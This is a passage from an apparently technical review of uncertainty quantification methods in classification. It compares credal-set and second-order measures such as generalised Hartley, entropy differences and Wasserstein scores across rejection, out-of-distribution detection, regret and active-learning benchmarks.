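| Adjusted with 2 votes per image | 0.307 |
| Adjusted with 5 votes | 0.158 |
| Adjusted with 10 votes | 0.088 |
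| Adjusted with 50 votes | 0.026 |

The ensemble did no better than a network adjusted with two votes per image. Much of the improvement with more votes probably comes from the shrinking bias in vote entropy, since the method averages the entropies of small samples of votes. On FER+, the error fell from 0.349 with two votes to 0.041 with ten. But FER+ has only ten votes per image, so the reference in that experiment contains the same sampling error as the estimate, and comparing the two does not show it.

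The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty mostly showed objects at unusual angles or closely cropped, which people recognised easily. The images with the lowest ratio were mostly blurred or ambiguous. One of these showed a cat in a person's arms and looked clear to Ahdritz and colleagues, but the labellers had disagreed about it.

Like ordinary calibration, higher-order calibration guarantees only that estimates are right on average within a group, so the aleatoric estimate can be wrong for every photograph in it. A model that put every input into one group could be perfectly higher-order calibrated and still be unable to rank any two inputs by uncertainty, so a test of ordering is also needed.

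The labels must also be independent draws from the distribution of the outcome that the model predicts. Two careless doctors will make the aleatoric uncertainty look too large, while two with the same training may share a mistake and make it look too small. A second draw is impossible for some outcomes. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a health outcome occurs only once per patient, so a hospital predicting which patients will recover can't collect repeated labels.

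## Separating the measure from the model in tests on credal sets

Researchers have proposed many uncertainty measures for credal sets and test them mainly with rejection curves and out-of-distribution detection. The published numbers are hard to compare because the trained networks and the methods for building credal sets tend to differ from paper to paper.

The same measure can get very different results on the same pair of data sets. In the detection experiment by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, mutual information from an ensemble of five networks separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.872. Wang and colleagues also used five networks on these data sets, but mutual information got only 0.782. Their best measure on this test, a measure for credal sets called generalised Hartley, got 0.845. Generalised Hartley was therefore better by about 0.06 on the same networks,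 but comparing its score with the one from Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier would make mutual information look better by about 0.03.

### Predictor, construction and measure

The predictor determines the accuracy before any rejection and which errors there are to detect, and the method of constructing the credal set determines which distributions it contains. If two papers use different predictors, construction methods and uncertainty measures, any of the three could cause the gap between their curves.

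The construction of the credal set is the easiest choice to overlook. Suppose two networks give three labels the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). One common construction contains every mixture of the two outputs. Another, which Wang and colleagues use, takes the lowest and highest probability for each label and contains every distribution within those bounds. The second set is larger and includes, for example, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which is not a mixture of the two outputs. The gap between the highest and lowest entropy is about 0.25 bits in the first set and about 0.29 bits in the second, so a measure based on this gap gives different scores for the same networks on the same input.

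### How two measures reorder the same inputs

Most experiments on credal sets use some of these four quantities:

- **Upper entropy** is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, and usually serves as a measure of total uncertainty.
- **Lower entropy** is the lowest entropy of any distribution in the set, and serves as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.
- **Upper minus lower entropy** is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.
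- **Generalised Hartley** is another epistemic measure, which reflects how much probability the set leaves uncommitted between labels.

The formula for generalised Hartley is

$$\mathrm{GH}=\sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2|A|,$$

where $A$ runs over all groups of labels, $|A|$ is the number of labels in the group, and $m(A)$ is the probability that the credal set guarantees to the group beyond what it guarantees to smaller groups inside it. With two labels, a credal set is an interval $[a,b]$ for the probability of the positive label. It guarantees $a$ to the positive label and $1-b$ to the negative one. The remaining $b-a$ belongs only to the pair, and $\log_2 2=1$, so generalised Hartley is simply the width of the interval.

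Hüllermeier and colleagues illustrate the measures with coins. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, their credal set for the probability of heads is

$$\left[\frac{h}{n+2},\ \frac{h+2}{n+2}\right],$$

as if there had been two more tosses that nobody saw. Here are three such coins, with all scores in bits:

| Coin | Interval | Upper entropy | Lower entropy | Upper minus lower | Generalised Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
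| 4 heads in 8 tosses | [0.4, 0.6] | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 7 heads in 8 tosses | [0.7, 0.9] | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 3 heads in 6 tosses | [0.375, 0.625] | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Generalised Hartley depends only on the number of tosses, so it gives the two coins with eight tosses the same score and rejects the coin with six tosses first. The entropy difference rejects the coin with seven heads first and rates it about fourteen times as uncertain as the coin with four heads, because entropy barely changes with probability near one half but changes quickly near 0 or 1.

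Hüllermeier and colleagues find this counter-intuitive, because heads is the best prediction for every probability between 0.7 and 0.9, while the best prediction is unclear when the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6. But they point out that generalised Hartley measures uncertainty about the probability of heads, while the entropy difference measures uncertainty about how random the coin is. After four heads in eight tosses, the coin is almost certainly about as random as a coin can be. After seven heads, it could be quite predictable or not very predictable, so a high entropy difference is reasonable.

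That answer doesn't improve a rejection curve. Suppose half of a model's inputs resemble the coin with four heads and have a true probability of heads of 0.5, while the other half resemble the coin with seven heads and have a true probability of 0.8. The model always predicts heads, so its accuracy is 0.65. Rejecting half the inputs by entropy difference removes the more predictable coins and lowers accuracy to 0.5. Rejecting half by upper entropy removes the less predictable coins and raises accuracy to 0.8. Generalised Hartley gives both kinds of coin the same score, so accuracy stays at 0.65.

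### Changing only the measure

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* compared credal and Bayesian measures on rejection curves in 2021. A year later, Hüllermeier and colleagues published a better-known experiment that varied only the measure. They trained random forests of 100 trees on nine data sets with two labels, built one credal set per test input, and computed all their measures from that set. They repeated this for 100 random splits of each data set and averaged the curves. Every curve for a data set starts from the same accuracy, so the curves can differ only because the measures reject inputs in a different order.

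Two measures, both of them differences, did visibly worse than the rest. They were upper minus lower entropy and a measure of aleatoric uncertainty (upper entropy minus generalised Hartley). Hüllermeier and colleagues judged the curves by eye, without areas or error bars, and concluded that measures with better mathematical properties also work better in practice. The coins suggest a simpler explanation for the entropy difference's poor result, which is that it measures something other than the chance of an error.

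They also proposed a new measure of total uncertainty for two labels, $\min(1-a,\,b)$. If the model predicts the positive label, its chance of error is at most $1-a$, and if it predicts the negative label, at most $b$. The measure is therefore the worst-case chance of error for the safer of the two predictions. It equals 0.6 for the coin with four heads and 0.3 for the coin with seven. It is the sum of an epistemic part, the width $b-a$, and an aleatoric part, $\min(a,\,1-b)$. The total and its two parts all produced good curves.

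*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, from 2026, extends this approach to any number of labels by measuring distances between distributions. Its total uncertainty is one minus the highest probability that the set guarantees to any single label. Its epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between two distributions in the set, where distance is the biggest difference between the probabilities they give to the same group of labels. The motive was partly speed, because generalised Hartley adds up a term for every group of labels, and 100 labels form about $10^{30}$ groups.

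The experiments used one ensemble of ten classifiers for all the measures. The classifiers voted on the label, and the credal set contained all mixtures of their outputs. The table gives averages over 59 tabular data sets with at most ten labels, from the public KEEL collection. The area is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, and the next column gives the share of steps along the curve where accuracy did not fall.

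| Type | Measure | Area (%) | Steps without a fall (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Generalised Hartley | 87.1 | 65.9 | 8.7 |
| Epistemic | Upper minus lower entropy | 79.5 | 46.7 | 9.3 |
| Epistemic | Distance-based | 86.8 | 64.6 | 0.004 |
| Aleatoric | Upper entropy minus generalised Hartley | 83.8 | 52.4 | 18.1 |
| Aleatoric | Lower entropy | 89.2 | 77.6 | 0.001 |
| Aleatoric | Distance-based | 89.2 | 77.6 | 0.3 |
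| Total | Upper entropy | 88.4 | 73.0 | 9.3 |
| Total | Distance-based | 88.6 | 73.2 | 0.001 |

The same two subtracted measures come last in these numbers, which supports what Hüllermeier and colleagues saw by eye. With the entropy difference, rejecting more inputs lowered accuracy at more than half of the steps. The distance-based measures trail the best alternative by at most 0.3 percentage points in area, and computing epistemic uncertainty with them is about 2,000 times faster than with generalised Hartley. The paper also found its measures competitive on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the ensemble consisted of ten pretrained networks of different sizes and architectures.

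Lower entropy and the distance-based aleatoric score have larger areas than both total scores, although rejecting in order of total uncertainty is optimal. These facts are compatible because the optimal order uses the expected loss under the average prediction, whereas these total scores describe the worst distribution in the set, which a single outlying ensemble member can determine.

The paper treats a measure as tied with the best if its mean is within one standard error of the best mean, with the standard error computed from the spread across data sets. For the epistemic measures the spread is about 12 points, so the standard error is about 1.6 points and a gap of 0.3 counts as a tie. But most of that spread comes from some data sets being harder than others, which affects every measure alike. If the distance-based measure had scored exactly 0.3 points lower on all 59 data sets, it would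 still have counted as a tie. A better comparison would use the spread of the differences between the two measures on each data set.

### Credal sets and second-order distributions from the same networks

Wang and colleagues asked whether it is better to represent epistemic uncertainty with a credal set or with a second-order distribution. They derived both representations from the same network outputs and used the average output as the prediction for both, so that differences in network quality would not affect the comparison.

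They tested six measures on 14 benchmarks, six for rejection and eight for detection. They used six families of models, including ordinary ensembles of five networks, three kinds of ensemble that need less compute, and MC-dropout, and trained each model ten times per setting. For second-order distributions, they computed mutual information, label-wise variance and a Wasserstein measure. Label-wise variance adds up the variances of the networks' probabilities for each label. The Wasserstein measure finds the distribution closest to all the outputs and adds up their distances from it. For credal sets, they computed generalised Hartley, the entropy difference and maximum mean imprecision, which is the largest gap between the highest and lowest probability that the set allows for any group of labels.

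The table shows the results for ordinary ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations over the ten runs. The detection columns use house numbers and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Representation | Measure | Area under rejection curve | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | Mutual information | 0.9828 ± 0.0013 | 0.782 ± 0.009 | 0.885 ± 0.010 |
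| Second-order | Label-wise variance | 0.9836 ± 0.0011 | 0.781 ± 0.010 | 0.865 ± 0.010 |
| Second-order | Wasserstein | 0.9845 ± 0.0012 | 0.833 ± 0.008 | 0.891 ± 0.008 |
| Credal | Generalised Hartley | 0.9843 ± 0.0011 | 0.845 ± 0.007 | 0.897 ± 0.008 |
| Credal | Upper minus lower entropy | 0.9790 ± 0.0020 | 0.795 ± 0.013 | 0.891 ± 0.010 |
| Credal | Maximum mean imprecision | 0.9840 ± 0.0011 | 0.815 ± 0.008 | 0.880 ± 0.009 |

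In the rejection test, the choice of representation made almost no difference. Averaged over the six model families, the best measure for credal sets and the best for second-order distributions scored within 0.0003 of each other on all six benchmarks. The choice of measure mattered more. The entropy difference came last on every rejection benchmark, between 0.0009 and 0.0067 behind generalised Hartley.

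The detection test separated the measures more clearly. Generalised Hartley had the highest average AUROC on seven of the eight benchmarks. The entropy difference, which was last at rejection on every benchmark, had the highest on the eighth (0.931 against 0.917), where networks trained on pictures of clothing were tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that neither representation is better under every measure. Their design cannot support a much stronger conclusion, because no measure in the study applies to both representations. When generalised Hartley outperforms mutual information, the cause could be the credal set or the formula. All six scores are functions of the same few outputs, so the study in effect compares six ways to summarise how far apart those outputs are.

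The credal set discards some information about the networks' outputs. Suppose five networks give the positive label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on one input, and 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on another. The interval is [0.5, 0.9] for both inputs, so every credal measure gives them the same value. The Wasserstein measure ranks the second input as more uncertain, giving it 0.8 and the first 0.4. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this extra information helps little with rejection and may even hurt detection, at least in ensembles this small.

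### When the credal set is at fault

A single bad member can distort measures that depend only on the extremes of a credal set. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* starts with a set of ten reasonable models for Fashion-MNIST and for house numbers, then adds one that ignores the input and always assigns probability 1 to the same label. With this model included, the rejection curves reverse, and accuracy falls as the system rejects more inputs.

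Suppose the extra model always answers "coat". On a clear picture of a shirt, the good models give "coat" a probability of 0, and the extra model gives "shirt" a probability of 0. The lowest probability in the set is then 0 for both labels, and the distance-based total uncertainty is 1. On a blurred picture, every good model might give "coat" at least 0.05. This raises the lowest probability for "coat" to 0.05, and the total uncertainty falls to 0.95. The system therefore rejects the clear picture first.

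The paper attributes the problem to the credal set rather than the measures, which is fair, since no score can be better than the representation it summarises. But it also reports that its own measures seemed more sensitive to the extra model than the entropy and Hartley measures. Two measures that perform almost equally well on a sound ensemble may therefore differ on a faulty one, and only an experiment that deliberately changes how the credal set is constructed can show this.

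Another experiment fixes the measure and varies how the credal set is built, the reverse of the usual design. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) build a credal set from a single trained network. They raise or lower the network's raw output for one label until the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. The label's probabilities at the two limits are the ends of its interval, and a smaller fraction gives wider intervals.

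They compared this construction with five others on CIFAR-10, using the entropy difference to detect unfamiliar images with each one. The other constructions had slightly higher AUROCs but required training several networks, often around ten, instead of one. Comparing performance and the training required is useful for choosing a complete system, but it does not isolate the effect of the construction, because the competing methods also train different networks. The result might also depend on the measure. On the ensembles that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the entropy difference with generalised Hartley raised the AUROC on house numbers by 0.05, and other constructions might not gain equally.

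### Reading a near-tie

Near-ties are common in this literature. In 2020, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* compared an entropy-based approach with a likelihood-based one and found no systematic difference on rejection curves. The best credal and second-order measures are now also nearly tied.

Some measures tie by definition. Camelyon17, one of the data sets Wang and colleagues used, consists of microscope images of lymph nodes with two possible labels. With two labels, generalised Hartley and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the interval, so their scores are identical. This tie doesn't show whether the two measures would agree on a problem with more labels.

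Error bars can also make a small but consistent difference look like a tie. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein measure beat generalised Hartley by 0.0002, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.0012. That looks like noise. However, both measures score the same networks in each run, so a run with more accurate networks raises both areas together. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the measures run by run, and the Wasserstein measure was significantly better. (The averages over all six families have even less informative error bars. For one Camelyon17 benchmark they are about 0.05, mostly because of the dropout networks, while the ordinary ensembles varied by only 0.002.)

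The difference is real but hardly matters. An area of 0.0002 corresponds to an average of 0.02 percentage points of accuracy, or one photograph when half of the 10,000 test photographs remain.

The rejection test is also too coarse to show much when the predictor is good. A classifier with 95% accuracy has an expected area of 0.95 if it rejects at random and about 0.999 if it rejects in a perfect order, so every useful score falls within a range of about 0.05. At 80% accuracy, the range runs from 0.80 to about 0.98, which is more than three times as wide. Wang and colleagues give the high accuracy of their networks as one reason for the small gaps. They add that different scores often reject similar inputs, and that accuracy may change little even when the rejected inputs differ.

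These explanations have different consequences for a hospital. Suppose two measures each reject 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays, 900 of them the same. If the classifier misread 30 of the 100 X-rays that only the first measure rejects, and 30 of the 100 that only the second rejects, it is equally accurate on the X-rays that each measure keeps. The choice of measure still decides which 100 of those 200 patients a radiologist sees. If both measures rejected the same 1,000 X-rays, the hospital could use the one that takes less compute. An accuracy–rejection curve looks the same in both cases, so a paper that reports a near-tie should also report how much the rejected sets overlap.

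The detection results suggest that the Wasserstein measure and generalised Hartley, despite their tie, order at least some inputs differently. On the same CIFAR-10 ensembles, generalised Hartley was ahead by 0.012 on house numbers, and this gap was also significant when Wang and colleagues compared the runs in pairs. This lead doesn't make generalised Hartley the more accurate measure of ignorance, since the ideal detector is a ratio of densities and not an epistemic score.

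All these experiments also omit an obvious competitor, one minus the largest average probability. This score needs no credal set, takes almost no time to compute from the same outputs, and is the right one to use, according to the theory of rejection, when performance is measured by counting errors. If it matched or beat the credal measures on the same predictions, the near-ties among those measures would matter much less when choosing a score for rejection.

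## Whether the tests rank uncertainty methods alike

Two measures that tie on rejection can score differently on out-of-distribution detection, as generalised Hartley and the Wasserstein measure did. The same can happen with whole methods, each with its own network and way of representing uncertainty. A paper could report only the test that was easiest to run if the same method won every test, but if the winners differ, calling a method the best means little without naming the test.

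### Nineteen methods, different winners

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran an early large comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods, ran eighteen of them on ImageNet starting from the same pretrained network, and compared them on thirteen tasks. A second-order distribution can be reduced to a single score in many ways, so they tried up to fourteen and kept the best.

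The best method depended on the task. Mahalanobis distance was best at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, probably because it was the only method that had trained on those corruptions. This advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger. Mahalanobis distance was also uncorrelated with disagreement among human labellers, while nearly all the other methods had correlations between 0.37 and 0.46.

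Even two tests of error detection can disagree. Evidential networks and PostNet, which learn a second-order distribution directly, were clearly the best at giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty scores than right ones. They lost this advantage on a summary of the accuracy–rejection curve because their predictions were less accurate.

Mucsányi and colleagues also checked whether the entropy decomposition yields two different quantities. On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods with a second-order distribution. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. They concluded that the decomposition fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

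### Regret as the reference

None of those tasks measured regret, although mutual information and similar scores are estimates of it. Regret is how far a predictor's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible. Paplhám and colleagues added a regret test and checked how well the usual tests agree with it. They used each method's epistemic estimate as its score in every test, and summarised the regret–coverage curve by its normalised area, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one.

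Regret requires the true label probabilities, so they used three sources of images with repeated labels and treated the votes as the truth. The sources were CIFAR-10H; DCIC, a suite of eight collections that includes plankton, trees and microscope images; and APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs for which several people guessed each subject's age.

They tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL and fifteen on DCIC. The table gives the rank correlation between two tests' rankings of the methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Where an entry has two numbers, the first is for near shifts and the second for far shifts. The DCIC column gives medians over the five collections on which the regret ranking was stable.

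| Tests compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and OOD detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| OOD detection and active learning | 0.34 / 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that two runs of the regret test rank the methods almost identically, so training noise alone does not explain the low agreement between tests on CIFAR-10H. But with only fourteen methods, a correlation below about 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and one of 0.18 is compatible with moderate agreement. The evidence is strong that detection and active learning agree with regret much less than selective prediction does, but weaker on whether they agree with it at all.

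The ranks of five methods on CIFAR-10H show what this means for someone choosing a method:

| Method | Far OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret, normalised area | Regret, raw area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| DDU | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Evidential network | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| SWAG | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

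DDU scores an image by how densely training images surround it in the network's feature space. SWAG samples networks from a normal distribution fitted to the weights recorded during training, and the mean-field network learns a separate distribution for each weight. Researchers would recommend DDU or the deep ensemble if they reported only detection, but the evidential network or SWAG if they reported only regret.

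DDU's results also show that detection performance depends on the kind of shift. DDU was the best detector here and had the highest average on DCIC, where the unfamiliar images came from other collections. It was the worst in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, where the unfamiliar images were corrupted versions of familiar ones. The two studies used different networks, but the kind of shift probably explains some of the reversal.

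For regret, the evidential network ranked first on the normalised area and last on the raw area. The normalised area measures only how well the score orders the network's regret, while the raw area also measures how much regret there is. The network's raw area was 0.81 nats, against 0.11 for SWAG (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

A likely explanation is that the network is extremely cautious. On a photograph that everyone labels "deer", the log-loss regret is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to "deer". A regret of 0.81 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.44, yet the network picked the right label 90% of the time. Regret that comes from caution is easy to rank because the caution is visible in the network's output. The normalised area separates the score from the predictor, but the model it ranks first can be one that few people would want to use.

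The regret ranking also depends on which loss the user chooses. When the Brier loss replaced log loss, the evidential network fell from 1st to 13th, and the two regret rankings correlate at only 0.42. Agreement between the regret and detection rankings rises to between 0.22 and 0.53 under the Brier and 0/1 losses.

### Why selective prediction agrees with regret

Paplhám and colleagues attribute the 0.96 for selective prediction to the images and the networks, rather than to an ordinary rejection curve being a good test of epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10H, true risk and true regret rank the photographs almost identically, so a score that does well on one test has to do well on the other.

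Treeversity#6, a DCIC collection of tree photographs, shows what happens when training on all the votes pulls the two orders apart.

| Training labels | Share of true risk that is regret | Correlation of risk and regret | Agreement of the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per photograph | 59% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| All votes | 23% | 0.52 | 0.25 |

With all the votes included, the two tests ranked the methods almost independently. The regret rankings from two training runs still correlated at 0.82, so noise in the regret test does not explain the drop in agreement between the two tests.

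This comparison is clean, but it covers only one collection. On Pig, another DCIC collection, networks trained on all the votes had a similarly low correlation between risk and regret, 0.50, but the two tests still agreed at 0.81. The tests can therefore disagree when risk and regret are weakly correlated, but they do not always. How far they disagree also depends on which scores are compared.

Rejection curves become a less reliable substitute for the regret test as the predictor improves. A researcher with only one label per input cannot check how reliable the substitute is, because that requires knowing the true risk and regret.

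### Active learning as a test

Active learning uses uncertainty scores to select which inputs to label. It seems a natural test of epistemic uncertainty, since a label should help most where that uncertainty is highest. A typical experiment starts with a small labelled set, repeatedly labels the highest-scoring inputs and retrains the model, and averages the test accuracy over the rounds.

If only one more label is available, the best input to choose is the one whose label is expected to lower the risk of the retrained model most. Let $R(\mathcal D)$ be the average risk, over all inputs, of a model trained on the data $\mathcal D$. The best score is then

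$$s(x)=R(\mathcal D)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(\mathcal D\cup\{(x,y)\})\big].$$

The aleatoric part of the risk is the same before and after retraining, so it cancels, and $s(x)$ is the expected fall in regret over all inputs. An epistemic score instead estimates the regret at $x$ alone.

Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 shows an unusual implant and has a regret of 0.5. If labelling it doesn't improve the model on other X-rays, average regret falls by at most 0.00005. Another kind of X-ray makes up 20% of the inputs and has a regret of 0.05. If one label halves that, average regret falls by 0.005, a hundred times as much. Ranking by an accurate epistemic score would still put the implant first in the radiologist's queue.

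Mutual information, a standard epistemic score, is the right criterion for choosing a single input to label when the goal is to learn as much as possible about a Bayesian model's parameters. It is also the expected regret under log loss. However, benchmarks measure accuracy after retraining, not information about parameters. They also request labels in large batches, and the inputs with the highest individual scores may all provide the same information.

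Paplhám and colleagues tested the assumption behind active learning directly. The images in their pool had votes, so they could compute the current model's true regret on each image and request labels where it was highest. Epistemic scores only estimate this regret, so none could be more accurate than the computed values.

On DCIC, with one label per image, choosing by true regret gave a lower average accuracy than choosing at random on six of seven collections, in every training run. With the full votes as labels, it stayed within 3% of random choice. Standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, did better than the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. On APPA-REAL, the true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods, but for ten of them the method's own score did better than the true regret.

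The averages over rounds make choosing images by true regret look somewhat worse than it was. With one label per plankton photograph, this method averaged 85.6% accuracy over the rounds, against 87.2% for random choice, but it finished at 89.9%, against 87.5%. It also finished ahead of random choice on four other collections. The first images it selects may be odd ones that help only after the model has learned the common ones. Whether true regret is a bad guide to labelling therefore depends partly on whether the user cares about accuracy during labelling or at the end.

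A second problem with the active-learning test is that its result can depend on how well the predictor learns, as well as on its uncertainty measure. On CIFAR-10, the mean-field Bayesian network came last with an average accuracy of 62%, while an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen images reached 78%. The Bayesian network may have chosen images badly, but it may also learn less from a few thousand labels.

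To remove this confusion, Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing images that all retrained the same kind of network. Under log loss, higher average accuracy correlated strongly with lower average regret in the retrained networks (0.76), but only weakly with how well an epistemic score ordered that regret (0.17). Under 0/1 loss the correlations were 1.00 and 0.11, but the first follows almost by arithmetic, since accuracy is one minus aleatoric uncertainty minus regret. Active learning results therefore depend much more on producing a good model than on recognising where the model is bad.

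### Correlated estimates and the Pareto gap

Mucsányi and colleagues treat a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates as a failure. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can also be correlated, as they are on CIFAR-10H (0.87). Accurate estimates of the two would then be correlated too.

Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this, noting that ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so models know less about them. They estimated that this makes a correlation of at most 0.45 unavoidable. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's uncertainty, which shows that scores can be weakly correlated on the same images.

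Neither argument is conclusive. The 0.45 is the correlation between human disagreement and the models' epistemic scores, and errors in those scores could make it lower than the correlation between the true quantities. The pair with a correlation of 0.15 shows that two scores can differ, but not that either is accurate, because two sets of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

A better check asks whether a method's two estimates, used together, can do what the true quantities can do. For any limits on risk and regret, the best selector thresholds a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts. The Pareto gap measures how close a method comes to these best selectors:

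1. Use the votes to compute the true parts, and record the share rejected, the risk and the regret for the best selectors at many weights and thresholds.
2. Do the same for selectors that threshold a weighted sum of the method's two estimates. Risk and regret are both expressed relative to their values with no rejection.
3. For each of the best selectors, find the method's nearest one. With $u$ as the best selector's three values and $v$ as the method's, the distance is

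$$d^+(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\max(v_j-u_j,\,0)^2}.$$

4. Average the distances and divide by the average for a random order, so that 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random.

Only the values on which the method is worse add to the distance. Suppose one of the best selectors rejects 20% of inputs and has a relative risk of 0.50 and a relative regret of 0.40. The method's nearest selector rejects 25% and has a relative risk of 0.60 and a relative regret of 0.35. The distance is $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.10^2}\approx 0.11$, and the method's lower regret does not reduce it.

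On CIFAR-10H the median gap was 0.27. The evidential network had the smallest gap, 0.06, and its two estimates had a correlation of 0.999. It ranked worst of the fourteen by the correlation criterion, yet its scores came closest to the best selectors. Correlation alone is a bad criterion because risk and regret order the photographs almost identically, so one good score can work for every trade-off between them.

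The methods may still fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. CIFAR-10H cannot show whether separate estimates are useful, because they are hardly needed there. On Pig and Treeversity#6, with networks trained on all the votes, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts were only weakly correlated (−0.16 and 0.15 respectively), so a method that separated them should benefit. Yet the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates lowered the median gap by only 4% and 9% compared with the best single score, leaving it at 0.40 and 0.28. Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights on the test images, which if anything makes the combined estimates look better.

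So Mucsányi and colleagues were probably right that current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty badly, but the correlation they reported did not prove it. The better evidence comes from two collections, and on one of them, Pig, the agreement between two training runs on the regret ranking was only 0.56.

### What the regret benchmark counts as ignorance

The regret benchmark also uses a proxy, with labellers' votes in place of the true probabilities. If a network is right to differ from the labellers, the benchmark still counts the difference as regret. The votes also contain labellers' mistakes and sampling error from small numbers of votes.

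The benchmark also compares each network with the best possible predictor, whether or not a network of that design could match it. The measured regret therefore includes error from the limits of the model class and from failures of training, as well as from a lack of data. A Bayesian network's mutual information covers only uncertainty about the network's own parameters, so it can score worse because of errors it was not designed to express.

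A researcher who wants to know whether a score tracks missing data needs to know why a prediction is worse than it could be, while a user deciding whether to rely on the prediction mostly does not. Some of the regret comes from missing data, since a network's average regret fell from 2.19 to 0.59 nats as Paplhám and colleagues raised the number of CIFAR-10 labels from 2,000 to 10,000. They do not break down the remaining regret by cause.

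### Simulated data and retrained networks

Simulation can separate those causes. Researchers who write the process that generates the data know the true probabilities without needing annotators' votes, and they can draw as many training sets as they like. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) used this approach in *Position* to argue that current epistemic estimates are incomplete.

Their inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcomes follow

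$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\,x^4).$$

The curve oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, so nearly all uncertainty there should be epistemic. On the right, the curve is smooth and the noise is large, so most of the uncertainty should be aleatoric.

They drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks on each, with different random starting weights. The spread of the 200 predictions has two parts:

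$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{start}}(\hat y)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{data}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[\hat y]\big).$$

The first part comes from the randomness of training, and the second from the random draw of the training set. A deep ensemble trains all its networks on the same data, so disagreement among them can reflect only the first part.

The 200 networks serve as a reference for the spread, but they can all be wrong in the same way. On the left of the simulated curve, they smoothed over the oscillations, and no amount of disagreement between them could reveal this shared error, or bias. A network that also estimates the noise makes matters worse. If the true value is $f(x)$ and the network predicts $\hat f(x)$, its expected noise estimate is

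$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2(x)\big]=\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2(x).$$

Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and every network's prediction is off by the same 0.5. The estimated noise variance is then 0.26, and the epistemic estimate is close to zero. The ensemble therefore classifies almost all of the uncertainty as noise, although most of it comes from the networks' shared error.

This happened in the simulation. With 500 training examples, the deep ensemble's predictions were off by 0.10 on average, which is at least 0.010 as a squared error, while its average epistemic variance was 0.004. The other results were less uniform. Jiménez and colleagues describe the estimates of all eight methods as falling below the reference, but their averages contradict this for some of them:

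| Source of the epistemic variance | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| MC-dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 500 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples networks from an approximate Bayesian posterior, gives estimates about 29 times the reference, and the Laplace approximation gives estimates about 37 times as large as the reference. Jiménez and colleagues interpret high values from Bayesian methods as a sign that the methods failed to learn the function, not as correct estimates of the spread. Whether or not they are right, the results support the narrower conclusion that these methods do not measure the same quantity, so a user cannot assume that every estimate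 is a lower bound.

Ensembles gave similar results on a real data set. The researchers divided 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each to predict the length of a trip. The total spread was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the randomness of training. A deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, which is close to the spread from training randomness that an ensemble can measure but leaves out the spread due to the choice of data.

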